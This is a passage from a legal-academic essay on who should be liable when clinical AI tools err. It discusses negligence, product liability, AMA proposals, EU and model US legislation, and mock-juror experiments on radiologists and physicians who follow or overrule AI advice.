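*Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage*, a later decision that Berz does not discuss, sets a further limit. A widower blamed his wife's fatal cancer on asbestos at the garage where she had worked. Because the garage had no air monitoring records, he wanted the judge to adopt his expert's higher estimate of her exposure. According to the extracts in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 260* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that missing records do not require a judge to ignore facts established by other evidence. The principle matters most when the two sides' accounts conflict and one side's failure to produce evidence has hampered the other.

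Suppose a patient claims that the software flagged a tumour and the radiologist ignored it, while the radiologist says it flagged nothing. If the hospital has deleted the output, a judge could reasonably favour the patient. But if experts run the same version of the software on the stored scan and it flags nothing, the missing log won't be enough to prove the claim. The hospital's explanation for the deletion also matters. Bourne-Arton, in *Claimant benevolence in a clinical negligence setting*, quotes a 2019 ruling that a failure to produce relevant documents may turn the other side's evidence into proof.

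These inferences mainly help with claims of negligent use. They do little for a patient who complains that a hospital never ran the software, because that hospital has no outputs to lose.

### The comparison with drugs

Berz defends demanding explanations from software even though doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. A doctor who hasn't studied a drug's trials, she argues, can still rely on the drug having met clear standards of safety and efficacy, and she thinks the approval process for AI gives no comparable assurance. The Oxford Law Blogs version adds that doctors don't have to compare a drug with their own judgment, as they do with a diagnostic tool.

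Her first reply amounts to a demand for better evidence, which a large randomised trial, like the Swedish one on mammography, can supply without explaining individual outputs. Her second reply is better. Unlike a pill, software can produce a finding that conflicts with the doctor's, such as no tumour where a radiologist sees one, and somebody has to decide which is right.

However, an explanation is useful only if it improves that decision, and Berz accepts that explanations and confidence scores sometimes overwhelm doctors. Other scholars disagree about whether explanations are necessary at all. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) collects arguments for and against requiring them. One argument for explanations is that doctors are responsible for their decisions and so need to be able to justify them. One argument against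 is that accuracy is enough for responsible use.

Making interpretability a condition of the duty is also awkward because a hospital that buys an opaque tool faces fewer claims for ignoring it. A court could avoid this by treating a poor explanation as one reason to overrule the tool and weighing it against the tool's performance in trials with similar patients.

### Waiting for endorsement

A harder objection is that institutions can be slow, and patients may suffer in the meantime. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (2026), a paper by radiologists, suggests that as AI use becomes widespread, failing to use a high-performing tool could itself be a breach. Berz does not fully answer the problem of delay, but she would still wait for endorsement, arguing that bodies such as NICE have the resources to make sounder decisions than an individual doctor.

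Waiting to adopt AI has sometimes been sensible. While NICE was limiting chest X-ray software to research, a randomised trial called LungIMPACT tested whether AI could speed up diagnosis by moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. The median time for a radiologist to report an X-ray fell from 47 hours to 34, according to UHB's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reports no significant reduction in the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis. The trial did not test whether AI helps radiologists spot more cancers, but it shows that a tool can do its own task well without helping patients. An institution is better placed to discover this than a doctor reading one scan at a time.

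NICE isn't especially reluctant to endorse new tools either. *NICE evaluations of AI and digital technologies* (Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, 2026) counts 236 digital technologies, including AI and apps, in 33 evaluations. Of the 27 completed evaluations, 23 recommended at least some of the technologies for early or routine use. But 28 of the 33 used a process for products whose evidence is still at an early stage. Doctors may therefore get permission to use a tool fairly soon, while the full endorsement that would create Berz's duty could take years longer.

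Requiring endorsement in every case would also fit poorly with older law. Nobody had officially endorsed radios for tugboats, and the guidance on carbon dioxide monitors was fairly soft when a jury blamed a hospital for not having them. In England, judges can use *Bolitho* to fault doctors who ignore available diagnostic technology, even if their colleagues would have done the same. Since the agreement of the whole profession may not protect these doctors, it would be strange if the lack of a NICE endorsement did.

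Her framework works better if courts treat endorsement as strong evidence of a duty rather than a condition for one. Most hospitals could then safely wait for NICE's endorsement. A hospital whose own audit had shown the software catching cancers that its radiologists missed would find it much harder to explain why it did nothing.

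## The view that user liability burdens the wrong party

Suppose a hospital adopts a well-tested AI tool, and a doctor follows a recommendation from it that turns out to be wrong. If the patient sues the doctor, the court has to ask what a careful doctor would have done differently. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, argues that the answer will often be "nothing". The patient would then lose, because nobody is negligent for failing to do the impossible. AI could therefore reduce injuries overall and still leave the people it injures without compensation.

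Other critics fear that courts will blame the doctor anyway, although the developer and the hospital had far more control over the error. Selbst worries mainly that patients will go uncompensated, while these critics worry mainly that users will have to pay unfairly, but both doubt that suing the user will work well.

Selbst focuses on decision-assistance tools, which make a recommendation to a person who then acts on it. He gives four reasons why negligence law is hard to apply to them.

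### Errors that a careful user cannot see

Some software copies a human ability, so people can see its mistakes, as when a car's vision system fails to recognise a bus. Selbst thinks errors are much harder to catch in software that looks for patterns people cannot find. If a diagnostic tool suggests a rare disease that the doctor had not considered, the doctor has no principled basis for believing or rejecting the suggestion, because the tool is useful precisely when it notices what doctors miss.

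Some errors are never discovered. If a patient gets worse on a drug that the software chose, it may be impossible to tell whether the choice was wrong, because another drug might have been worse. A wrong diagnosis is usually discovered, but often only because it has already injured the patient.

A court can still ask whether adopting the tool was reasonable. But if it was, Selbst argues, the court cannot blame the doctor for missing an error that no doctor could have detected, because that would turn negligence into strict liability. He expects courts to find the doctor not liable instead.

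This claim is narrower than the common complaint that AI is unpredictable. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that one expert took for a mistake. The move was surprising, but the program was still playing Go. Similarly, a doctor can easily foresee that a diagnostic tool may make mistakes, but not which diagnoses will be wrong.

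Explanations can help users catch a model's errors. Researchers who built a readable model of pneumonia risk found that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because such patients noticed symptoms early and got emergency treatment. A doctor who saw that could overrule the model, and failing to do so might be malpractice. But if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, Selbst points out, doctors would not have known how to interpret the link. Users can also learn how a tool behaves through experience. Staff in Duke University's hospitals developed new intuitions about a sepsis detector after working with it for some time.

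The strength of this argument depends on how easily the user can check the tool's output. It is strong for predictions about how one patient will respond to treatment, but weak for a chatbot's legal citations, which a lawyer can check. Scan-reading software falls in between, because a radiologist can examine a spot the software has marked, but can catch the tumours it missed only by reading the whole scan.

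### The limits of attention

People also miss errors they could have seen. "Level 3" cars drive themselves but hand control back to the driver when the software can't handle a situation. Drivers are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them and then taking over within seconds, and some carmakers planned to skip Level 3 for that reason.

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns of dangerous drug combinations. It often gives so many warnings that doctors ignore them or turn them off. Michael Greenberg and Susan Ridgely, whom Selbst quotes, noted that the software also keeps a record of the ignored warnings, which could increase the doctor's malpractice risk.

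A court could demand exceptional vigilance from users of AI tools, which would lead fewer people to use them, or accept the attention an average person can manage, which would leave more injured people uncompensated. Negligence law already holds people liable for brief lapses that everyone has, such as a driver's glance away from the road. Selbst thinks people tolerate this because it is the exception. With tools that need constant watching, such lapses could become the main cause of accidents.

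The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for unfair cases of user liability, in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The usual example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. As Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

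The case is an imperfect example. Boredom may explain why the driver was streaming a television show, but a careful driver would not have done so. The case was also criminal. In a civil claim, the employer would normally have to pay, and here the company did pay the family. The financial risk that Elish describes is therefore greatest for people with no employer to pay the claim, such as a doctor who owns a practice.

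Selbst accepts that courts could make users pay for lapses they could hardly avoid, or could excuse users and leave the injured without compensation. The outcome depends largely on how jurors assign blame, which researchers have tested in experiments.

### Hacked software and unequal errors

Selbst's third reason is that AI brings software vulnerabilities into decisions that people used to make without software. Researchers have changed a medical system's diagnosis of a mole by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. If an attacker made a malignant mole look benign to the software, it is unclear whether a doctor who relied on the software's result would be liable.

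A doctor could hardly be expected to detect this, but the hospital's IT department might have prevented it. American regulators already expect companies to take basic precautions such as encryption, firewalls and regular software updates, and a court could ask whether the hospital took them. This seems to be more a reason to sue the hospital instead of the doctor than a problem for negligence law itself.

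The fourth reason is bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors working alone carelessly miss a condition in 50 of every 1,000 women and 40 of every 1,000 men who have it, and that a new tool cuts this to 48 women and 10 men. Before the tool arrived, all 50 women had a malpractice claim. On Selbst's reasoning, the 48 women whose condition is still missed have no claim and lose their compensation, because their doctors reasonably relied on a tool that was better for both sexes.

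This argument has a gap. If a reasonable doctor working alone would have spotted the condition, a patient can argue that a reasonable doctor with the tool should have spotted it too. The women lose their claims only if courts treat following the software as sufficient care, which is a good reason for courts not to treat it that way.

The US government has since tried to address bias through regulation. The American Medical Association, the country's largest physicians' group, notes that a federal anti-discrimination rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, a requirement the association opposed when the rule was proposed. A doctor can do little to comply unless the developer publishes separate results for women and men.

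Selbst would start with legislation requiring developers to build interpretable and transparent tools. If that were not enough, he would look to other ways of preventing accidents or compensating victims. But he objects to moving all responsibility to manufacturers, because that would let professionals who use these tools escape theirs "by buying a fancier computer".

### Human oversight as a legal standard

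Many lawmakers have responded to the risks of AI by requiring a person to supervise it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, objects that such laws require someone to be present without ensuring that they can supervise the system.

Some of the evidence comes from outside medicine. In a 2016 experiment, every participant followed a robot guide during a simulated fire, even though it had malfunctioned earlier. Before the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. The mammogram experiment with wrong AI suggestions provides similar evidence.

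Htin then applies the Hand formula. If software detects pixel patterns that the human eye cannot see, no amount of effort would let a doctor verify its output. The burden of checking "effectively approaches infinity", so skipping the check is not negligent. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Htin's warning that the doctor will become a "liability sponge", which is much the same as Elish's crumple zone. Htin's explanation is that hindsight may lead a court that knows the patient was harmed to assume that somebody skipped a precaution.

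The formula is more useful when a court applies it to the hospital as well as the doctor. Suppose prescribing software shows each doctor 100 warnings a shift, and checking a warning properly takes $3 of the doctor's time. If one warning in 100,000 would prevent an injury costing $200,000, each check prevents $2 of expected harm, so a doctor who skips the checks is not negligent under the formula.

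Now suppose a filter costing $10 a shift would remove 90 of the 100 warnings, all of them false alarms. Checking the other ten would cost $30. The hospital could then prevent $200 of expected harm per shift for $40, so it is negligent if it doesn't install the filter. Once the filter is installed, checking a warning costs $3 and prevents $20 of expected harm, so a doctor who ignores one is negligent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a system's bad design can be a defense for its user but not for whoever installed it.

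Htin proposes three duties along these lines:

- Deployers would have to design the work around what people can actually do. A judge might write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a computer's risk score, for instance. Staff would also train for the software's failures, as American railway workers must learn the limits of automatic train control.
- Developers would have to show that their systems are robust. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised risk-management standard.
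- Deployers and developers would have to keep monitoring a system in use, report serious failures and near misses to a central database, and fix known faults.

Courts could impose most of the first duty now, because it only requires a hospital to take cost-effective precautions. The reporting duty answers Selbst most directly, because an error that no single doctor could have foreseen becomes foreseeable once fifty hospitals have reported it.

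The second duty is riskier because a company can document every step of a risk-management process and still release a poor tool. Under Htin's plan, following any widely recognised standard would count as initial evidence of reasonable care, and Texas already gives some protection to developers who follow one. Courts would have to remain willing to question whether a company that followed a standard had in fact taken reasonable care, as American judges have usually done with technical standards.

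### What the American Medical Association wants

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework that gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI distinct duties to prevent harm, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The association argues that physicians cannot be the last line of defence when so much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control. The framework followed the AMA's recent guidance on how organisations should govern clinical AI, according to Muoio (2026) in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*.

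The AMA also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. These clauses commit a customer to covering the software company's losses if someone sues, so a hospital that signs one may end up paying for the developer's mistake.

In November the association went further and called for federal and state legislation. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) sets out its demands. Physicians who use an AI product as intended would be protected from liability if it injures a patient. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires the use of a particular product would be responsible for that product's harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

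Earlier AMA policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, already called for assigning "all applicable liability" to whoever requires doctors to use AI. It also called for developers of autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

The AMA has an obvious interest in limiting physicians' liability for AI errors, since its members would otherwise pay some of the claims. In its recommendations for the White House's AI plan, it supported such limits and said that fear of liability makes doctors hesitate to adopt AI. That interest doesn't make its proposals wrong, but they should be judged separately, because publishing performance data would help patients whoever pays for mistakes, while limiting liability would mainly help doctors.

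Other groups would also like someone else to carry the burden. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance. Device makers want regulators to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. Harvard's Glenn Cohen warns in Medical Brief that the parties to a lawsuit may blame one another or have already shifted liability between themselves by contract.

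According to Bettelheim, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful death case because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If Alabama had also shielded the doctors, without making the developer responsible, the patient's family might have had nobody to sue.

### Treating AI as a product

Products liability is the main alternative to suing the user. The injured person has to prove that a product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. Under the American tests that Selbst summarises, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own blueprint, like a soda bottle that explodes. Courts decide whether the design itself is defective by asking either whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer or whether the product was less safe than consumers expect. A maker can also be liable for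 failing to warn.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a July 2026 model bill by Tsalidis for the Future of Life Institute, would define the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. This would settle, for those models, the open question of whether software is a product. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The bill is separate from the institute's proposal on catastrophic harm.

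The bill would keep the existing tests for a defect but tell courts what to consider. One factor, which directly addresses the moral crumple zone, is whether a person could realistically have understood the model and stopped it in time. A control that is impractical in real conditions would not protect the developer. Courts would also look at the developer's testing, security and safeguards against misuse. If the developer failed to keep records for six years, a court could infer that the missing records would have counted against it.

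The bill protects users less than it first appears to, however. It defines "deployer" to include anyone who uses a frontier model, which seems to cover a doctor. Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct helped cause the harm would be *jointly and severally liable*, so the victim could collect the full amount from any of them. A doctor who paid could seek contributions from the others. But once a court found the model defective, the bill would not expressly require proof that the doctor had been careless. It would also leave ordinary negligence claims in place.

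As the AMA would like, the bill would void any clause requiring a hospital to indemnify a frontier developer. But it excludes models built and used for a single well-defined task, so it would not cover most scan-reading software. It would matter more for a general-purpose assistant that summarises patients' records and suggests treatments.

The European Union has chosen a broader approach by revising its general law on defective products. The new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

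Htin highlights the directive's treatment of opaque systems. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a defect caused the injury, but the victim shows that the link is likely, a court must presume the link. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it. This could considerably help the owner of the burning fridge in the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' example, if the owner lived in the EU. The directive leaves each country's own law to decide whether a doctor used a tool carelessly.

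### How much users really choose

Defenders of negligence reply that users still control which tools they rely on and when. The UK taskforce expects professionals to investigate a system before using it on client work. Selbst agrees that a court can judge the decision to adopt a tool, even if it cannot fairly blame a user for missing an error they could not see.

This reply is good for a solicitor who chooses a chatbot for legal research, but much weaker for a hospital doctor whose employer has built the software into the patient records. The AMA is right that whoever chooses a tool should be responsible for that choice. But the organisation that chose it should not bear all the liability, because a doctor who has to use the tool can still notice that it has recommended penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy.

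Sometimes the user has no choice to make. Bettelheim describes how an AI system could misjudge the urgency of a case without the attending doctor knowing. Selbst's 2020 analysis concerns tools that advise a person, so it fits poorly where the software acts first. In such cases, a negligence claim would have to focus on the hospital's decision to use the system, or on the developer.

Negligence law can move responsibility towards the organisation without a new statute. *JAMA*'s *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) points out that, under a reasonable care standard, a doctor could cite guidance from bodies such as the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, to argue that the organisation is responsible. The doctor would still have to go through a lawsuit, which is part of what physicians want to avoid.

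### Whether a shield would weaken care

A doctor who used a tool reasonably is not negligent under existing law, so a liability shield would change the correct legal result mainly for doctors who were careless but still used the tool "as intended". It could also spare careful doctors the expense of a lawsuit and the risk of a mistaken verdict. Those benefits are real, but the shield would also excuse some doctors who should have checked.

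In the AMA's example, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify what information it used. If so, ordinary negligence law should excuse the physician. But if the physician could easily have found the missing result in the patient's record, a liability shield would remove a reason to look for it.

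The phrase "as intended" could also defeat the shield. If a vendor's instructions required physicians to independently verify every output, a doctor who relied on one output without verifying it would depart from the intended use and lose the protection. Vendors have a strong incentive to write such instructions, and the licence agreement in the Alabama case already contained a similar term. To make the shield workable, a legislature would have to define proper use itself, and its definition would probably be close to reasonable care.

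A narrower law could limit doctors' protection to cases where an organisation required the tool and the doctor had no practical way to detect the error. Patients would be safer if the same law made the organisation or the developer liable for the harm.

### Whether stricter liability would deter useful systems

The last objection is that making developers pay regardless of fault would keep good tools off the market. Ramakrishnan makes this argument about foundation models, and Htin calls strict liability for unforeseeable risks an "onerous tax on innovation" that could stifle open-source development.

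The objection has less force against the model bill and the EU directive, because both require a defect and so would not make a developer pay for every injury. When American courts decide whether a design is defective by asking if a reasonable, safer one was available, they apply a test quite close to negligence.

Even full strict liability might not keep a medical tool with paying customers off the market. Suppose a developer charges hospitals $20 a scan, and the tool unavoidably misses one cancer in every 50,000 scans, at a cost of $500,000. Strict liability would add $10 to the cost of each scan. A hospital that gains $100 from each scan would still buy the tool at $30. But a developer who gives a model away has no price to raise, so even a small expected liability could be a reason not to release it.

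The defect requirement that protects developers also leaves part of Selbst's original problem unsolved. If the tool is as safe as anyone could make it and carries proper warnings, but still hides a patient's cancer, the patient may have no claim for a defective design and no negligence claim against a doctor who used the tool carefully. The patient would receive compensation under full strict liability, or from a fund financed by a small charge on each scan.

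## How jurors judge professionals who follow or overrule AI

Froomkin and colleagues predict that doctors will hesitate to overrule AI, because a patient's lawyer could point to the software's better record. Selbst fears that courts will excuse doctors who carefully follow AI, leaving the patient without compensation. In the United States, both predictions depend on how jurors react. Researchers have tested jurors' likely reactions by giving members of the public short accounts of fictional lawsuits, varying what the AI advised or what the professional did, and comparing their judgments.

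### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that doctors who follow unusual advice from AI increase their risk of liability, because negligence law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this claim on American adults in March 2020, using a hypothetical case from Price, Gerke and Cohen.

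In the case, a woman with ovarian cancer needs chemotherapy. Her hospital routinely uses an approved AI system, which recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose. The treatment harms her in all four versions. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The analysis covers the 1,356 people who passed the comprehension checks and other screening.

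In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table shows the average ratings in both studies, arranged by the dose the patient received.

| Year and dose received | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
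| 2020, nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 2023, standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| 2023, nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. A doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice therefore scored slightly higher than one who gave the standard dose against its advice. The three scholars had predicted the opposite.

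The pattern was the same in 2023, but the AI's support added only 0.42 points and the standard dose only 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues, who include all three of the original researchers, rightly count this as a successful replication, but the apparent reward for agreeing with AI had shrunk by about two-thirds. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. These results don't support that prediction, though differences between the two groups of participants could also explain the drop.

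Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 physicians at German academic hospitals, because German courts usually rely on medical experts they appoint. The physicians judged the fictional doctor more leniently than laypeople did. They considered it about equally reasonable to accept standard and nonstandard advice from the AI, but less reasonable to reject standard advice. Relying on experts may therefore not remove the incentive to follow AI. In England, where a judge weighs the expert evidence, the physicians' answers may be a better guide than American jurors' answers.

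### A warning that the radiologist dismissed

A later experiment, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, asked participants to decide whether a radiologist was at fault, rather than give a rating out of seven.

The researchers recruited 1,334 American adults and used two cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site, participants answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

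Each case had five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the other four, the AI either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either learned how often the AI made mistakes or didn't.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the brain bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. For the lung cancer, 78.7% did. In both cases, participants were less likely to side with the patient if the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, for the brain bleed, 50% sided with the patient when the AI had missed it too, and just over 56% did when the account didn't mention AI.

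The AI's warning made the radiologist's position about 17 percentage points worse than having no AI, while its agreement improved it by only about six points. Fewer than 300 people read each version, so the six-point difference could easily be chance.

These results support Froomkin and colleagues on one important point, that overruling a correct warning seems risky. They offer less support for Selbst's expectation that courts will excuse the user, since half of the participants still blamed a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. But a radiologist can see a brain bleed on a scan, and Selbst's argument is strongest for errors that no user could detect.

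Both cases involve a disease that the radiologist missed, so the results also don't show that jurors reward every kind of deference to AI. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm may order another scan, but a patient who turns out to be healthy usually has little injury to sue over. Radiologists therefore have an incentive to act on the AI's warnings, but these figures give them no reason to keep quiet about a bleed they see when the AI hasn't flagged it. Bernstein worries that more radiologists will order tests defensively.

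Nor does it follow that using AI increases a radiologist's total legal risk. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 20 bleeds in 10,000 scans. With AI, the radiologist misses ten, having dismissed a correct warning in four of them. If every missed bleed led to a lawsuit and the survey percentages were the chances of losing, the radiologist would lose about 11 lawsuits without AI (20 × 0.56) and six with it:

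$$4 \times 0.729 + 6 \times 0.50 \approx 5.9$$

But if the radiologist dismissed so many correct warnings that there were still 19 misses, ten of them flagged by the AI, the expected number would be about 12. These miss counts are invented, but they illustrate how the penalty for overruling AI mainly hurts radiologists who have the software but rarely benefit from it.

### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

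Participants were more lenient toward the physician when they knew the AI's error rate. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, one-third of those who learned its *false omission rate*, the proportion of its all-clear results that are wrong, sided with the patient, compared with half of those who didn't. Bettelheim reports that learning an error rate also made participants less likely to rule against the physician when the physician and the AI had disagreed.

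Bernstein suggests that people often think of AI as "magic" and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation is plausible when the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, but less convincing when the AI also missed the bleed, since those participants already knew it had made a mistake. Perhaps they realised from the figure that some bleeds are hard to find, or that even a good reader misses a few.

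The most useful figure for a radiologist who dismissed a warning is the share of warnings that are false. In Berz's mammogram example, about 91% of the women with a positive result did not have cancer. Jurors who know this can see why a careful radiologist might dismiss many warnings, when they would otherwise have heard only about the one that turned out to be right.

This evidence can also hurt the doctor. If 95% of a tool's warnings were correct, a patient's lawyer would want to tell the jury. The defence would weaken as tools improved, which is reasonable because ignoring a warning is more careless when the tool is reliable.

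The figure also has to apply to the patients in the lawsuit, and NICE's review of chest X-ray software showed that published figures may not apply to them. If a hospital has never measured its tool's error rate on its own patients, the two sides' experts can argue over which published figure to use. A hospital that wants to protect its radiologists therefore has a reason to audit its software. Doctors would also find it easier to defend themselves if AI companies disclosed performance data, as the American Medical Association demands.

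### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's group then tested whether a radiologist's routine affects the verdict, in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 and described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The researchers reused the case in which an AI correctly flags a brain bleed and the radiologist misses it. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse.

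The 282 participants each read one of two versions. In the first, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the second, the radiologist looked before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who looked twice.

That is close to the 56% in the earlier study who sided with the patient when there was no AI. Reading the scan twice may therefore remove most of the penalty for overruling the software, although the two figures come from different groups of people.

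Participants may have been impressed that the second radiologist looked at the scan more often, or that this radiologist formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. The experiment didn't separate the two, so a hospital can't tell whether two readings after the AI's warning would provide the same protection. The AI also flagged the bleed in both versions, so the results don't show whether a second reading helps a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too.

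For patients, it matters more whether the second reading catches bleeds. In the invented case, the radiologist who looked twice missed the bleed both times, and the patient suffered the same injury. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result could help in practice, since wrong AI suggestions can sway even experienced radiologists. The experiment didn't test whether this makes radiologists more accurate, because it measured only jurors' opinions.

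A second reading also takes time that AI might otherwise save. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice must weigh that time against the lower legal risk. If insurers started asking for two readings, this could become a de facto rule before anyone had shown that it prevents injuries. A hospital could save some of that time by doing the second reading only when the radiologist and the AI disagree, as long as the radiologist always records an opinion first.

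### When jurors blame the software

Jurors may also want to blame the AI itself, which the law does not allow. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where that blame goes in an experiment with 199 Americans. Their four cases involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data, rather than medical malpractice. The manuscript case is the closest to professional negligence, because an editor had given an author's unpublished work to an AI system.

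Each participant judged two cases, dividing 100% of the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks for both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants blamed the AI more often in the cases that the researchers wrote to make the deploying company partly responsible. The AI received some of the fault in about 40% of answers on the manuscript case, compared with fewer than 10% on the weight-loss case.

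The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had given the same first answer in the manuscript case: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's share in different ways:

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes all the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
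| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Victim and user take more | 25% | 30% | 45% |

In many American states, courts reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Under these answers, a victim who lost $100,000 would be entitled to $90,000, $88,000 and $75,000. In the third, the company bears less of the fault than it did at the start.

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and count it in two ways. Assuming the company should absorb the AI's entire share, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 answers (73%). Assuming everyone's share should grow in proportion, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The 27% figure is better evidence that participants shifted blame unfairly, because the 73% figure includes people who kept the original proportions. The 73% figure matters more to someone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as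 it would for an employee.

The result gives some support to the moral crumple zone, since blame shifted to the user somewhat more often than to the victim. But it is weak evidence about doctors, because an injured patient usually has little to do with how a hospital uses AI. A jury might therefore blame the doctor more than these participants blamed the user, or it might put that blame on the hospital.

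Other research suggests that the public thinks doctors should be responsible for errors involving AI. *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) reports that 66.0% of the public held this view, compared with 57.3% of physicians. Fewer thought the vendor should be responsible: 32.9% of the public and 43.8% of physicians. However, the survey asked for general opinions, while jurors hear about a particular doctor.

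Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect from the deployer if the user couldn't pay. This wouldn't help when the blame shifts only to the victim, which happened in 23 of the 97 answers. It also wouldn't help a doctor whom the jury blamed too heavily, because the patient could collect the full award from the doctor alone.

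### Mixed results from audit cases

Experiments on how jurors judge auditors, who check companies' accounts, suggest that jurors don't always favour AI. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) studied audits in which software had identified many unusual items. Jurors found more negligence when AI chose which items to investigate than when audit staff chose.

*Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts* reports two experiments in which AI helped the defendant, an audit firm that appeared too close to its client. That appearance affected jurors' judgments of liability less when AI had carried out the work.

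These findings may be compatible. Jurors might see AI as a good remedy for a person's possible bias, but object when professionals hand it a decision they should make themselves. The doctors in the cancer experiment still made the final decision, which could explain why following AI helped them. No study has tested this explanation across professions, so it would be a mistake to apply the radiology results to an auditor or a solicitor.

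Professionals may respond to legal risk even if they misjudge jurors. Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008), in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, found that 118 auditors relied more on a computer's recommendations when the risk of a lawsuit was high. Froomkin and colleagues fear the same behaviour from doctors, though the auditors used much older software.

### From a questionnaire to a verdict

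Participants in the medical experiments read a short account and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence, including testimony from experts on both sides. Bernstein's participants largely had to guess at the medical standard, which real jurors are supposed to learn from those experts. An expert who explained why competent radiologists dismiss certain warnings might reduce the penalty for overruling AI, while an expert for the patient could increase it.

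More realistic experiments are possible. For *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006) sent 1,000 jury-eligible adults a DVD of a highly realistic malpractice trial. They filmed eight versions, which differed in, among other things, whether the doctor had used a scoring tool to make the diagnosis. Researchers could film similar trials involving AI and then have participants deliberate in groups.

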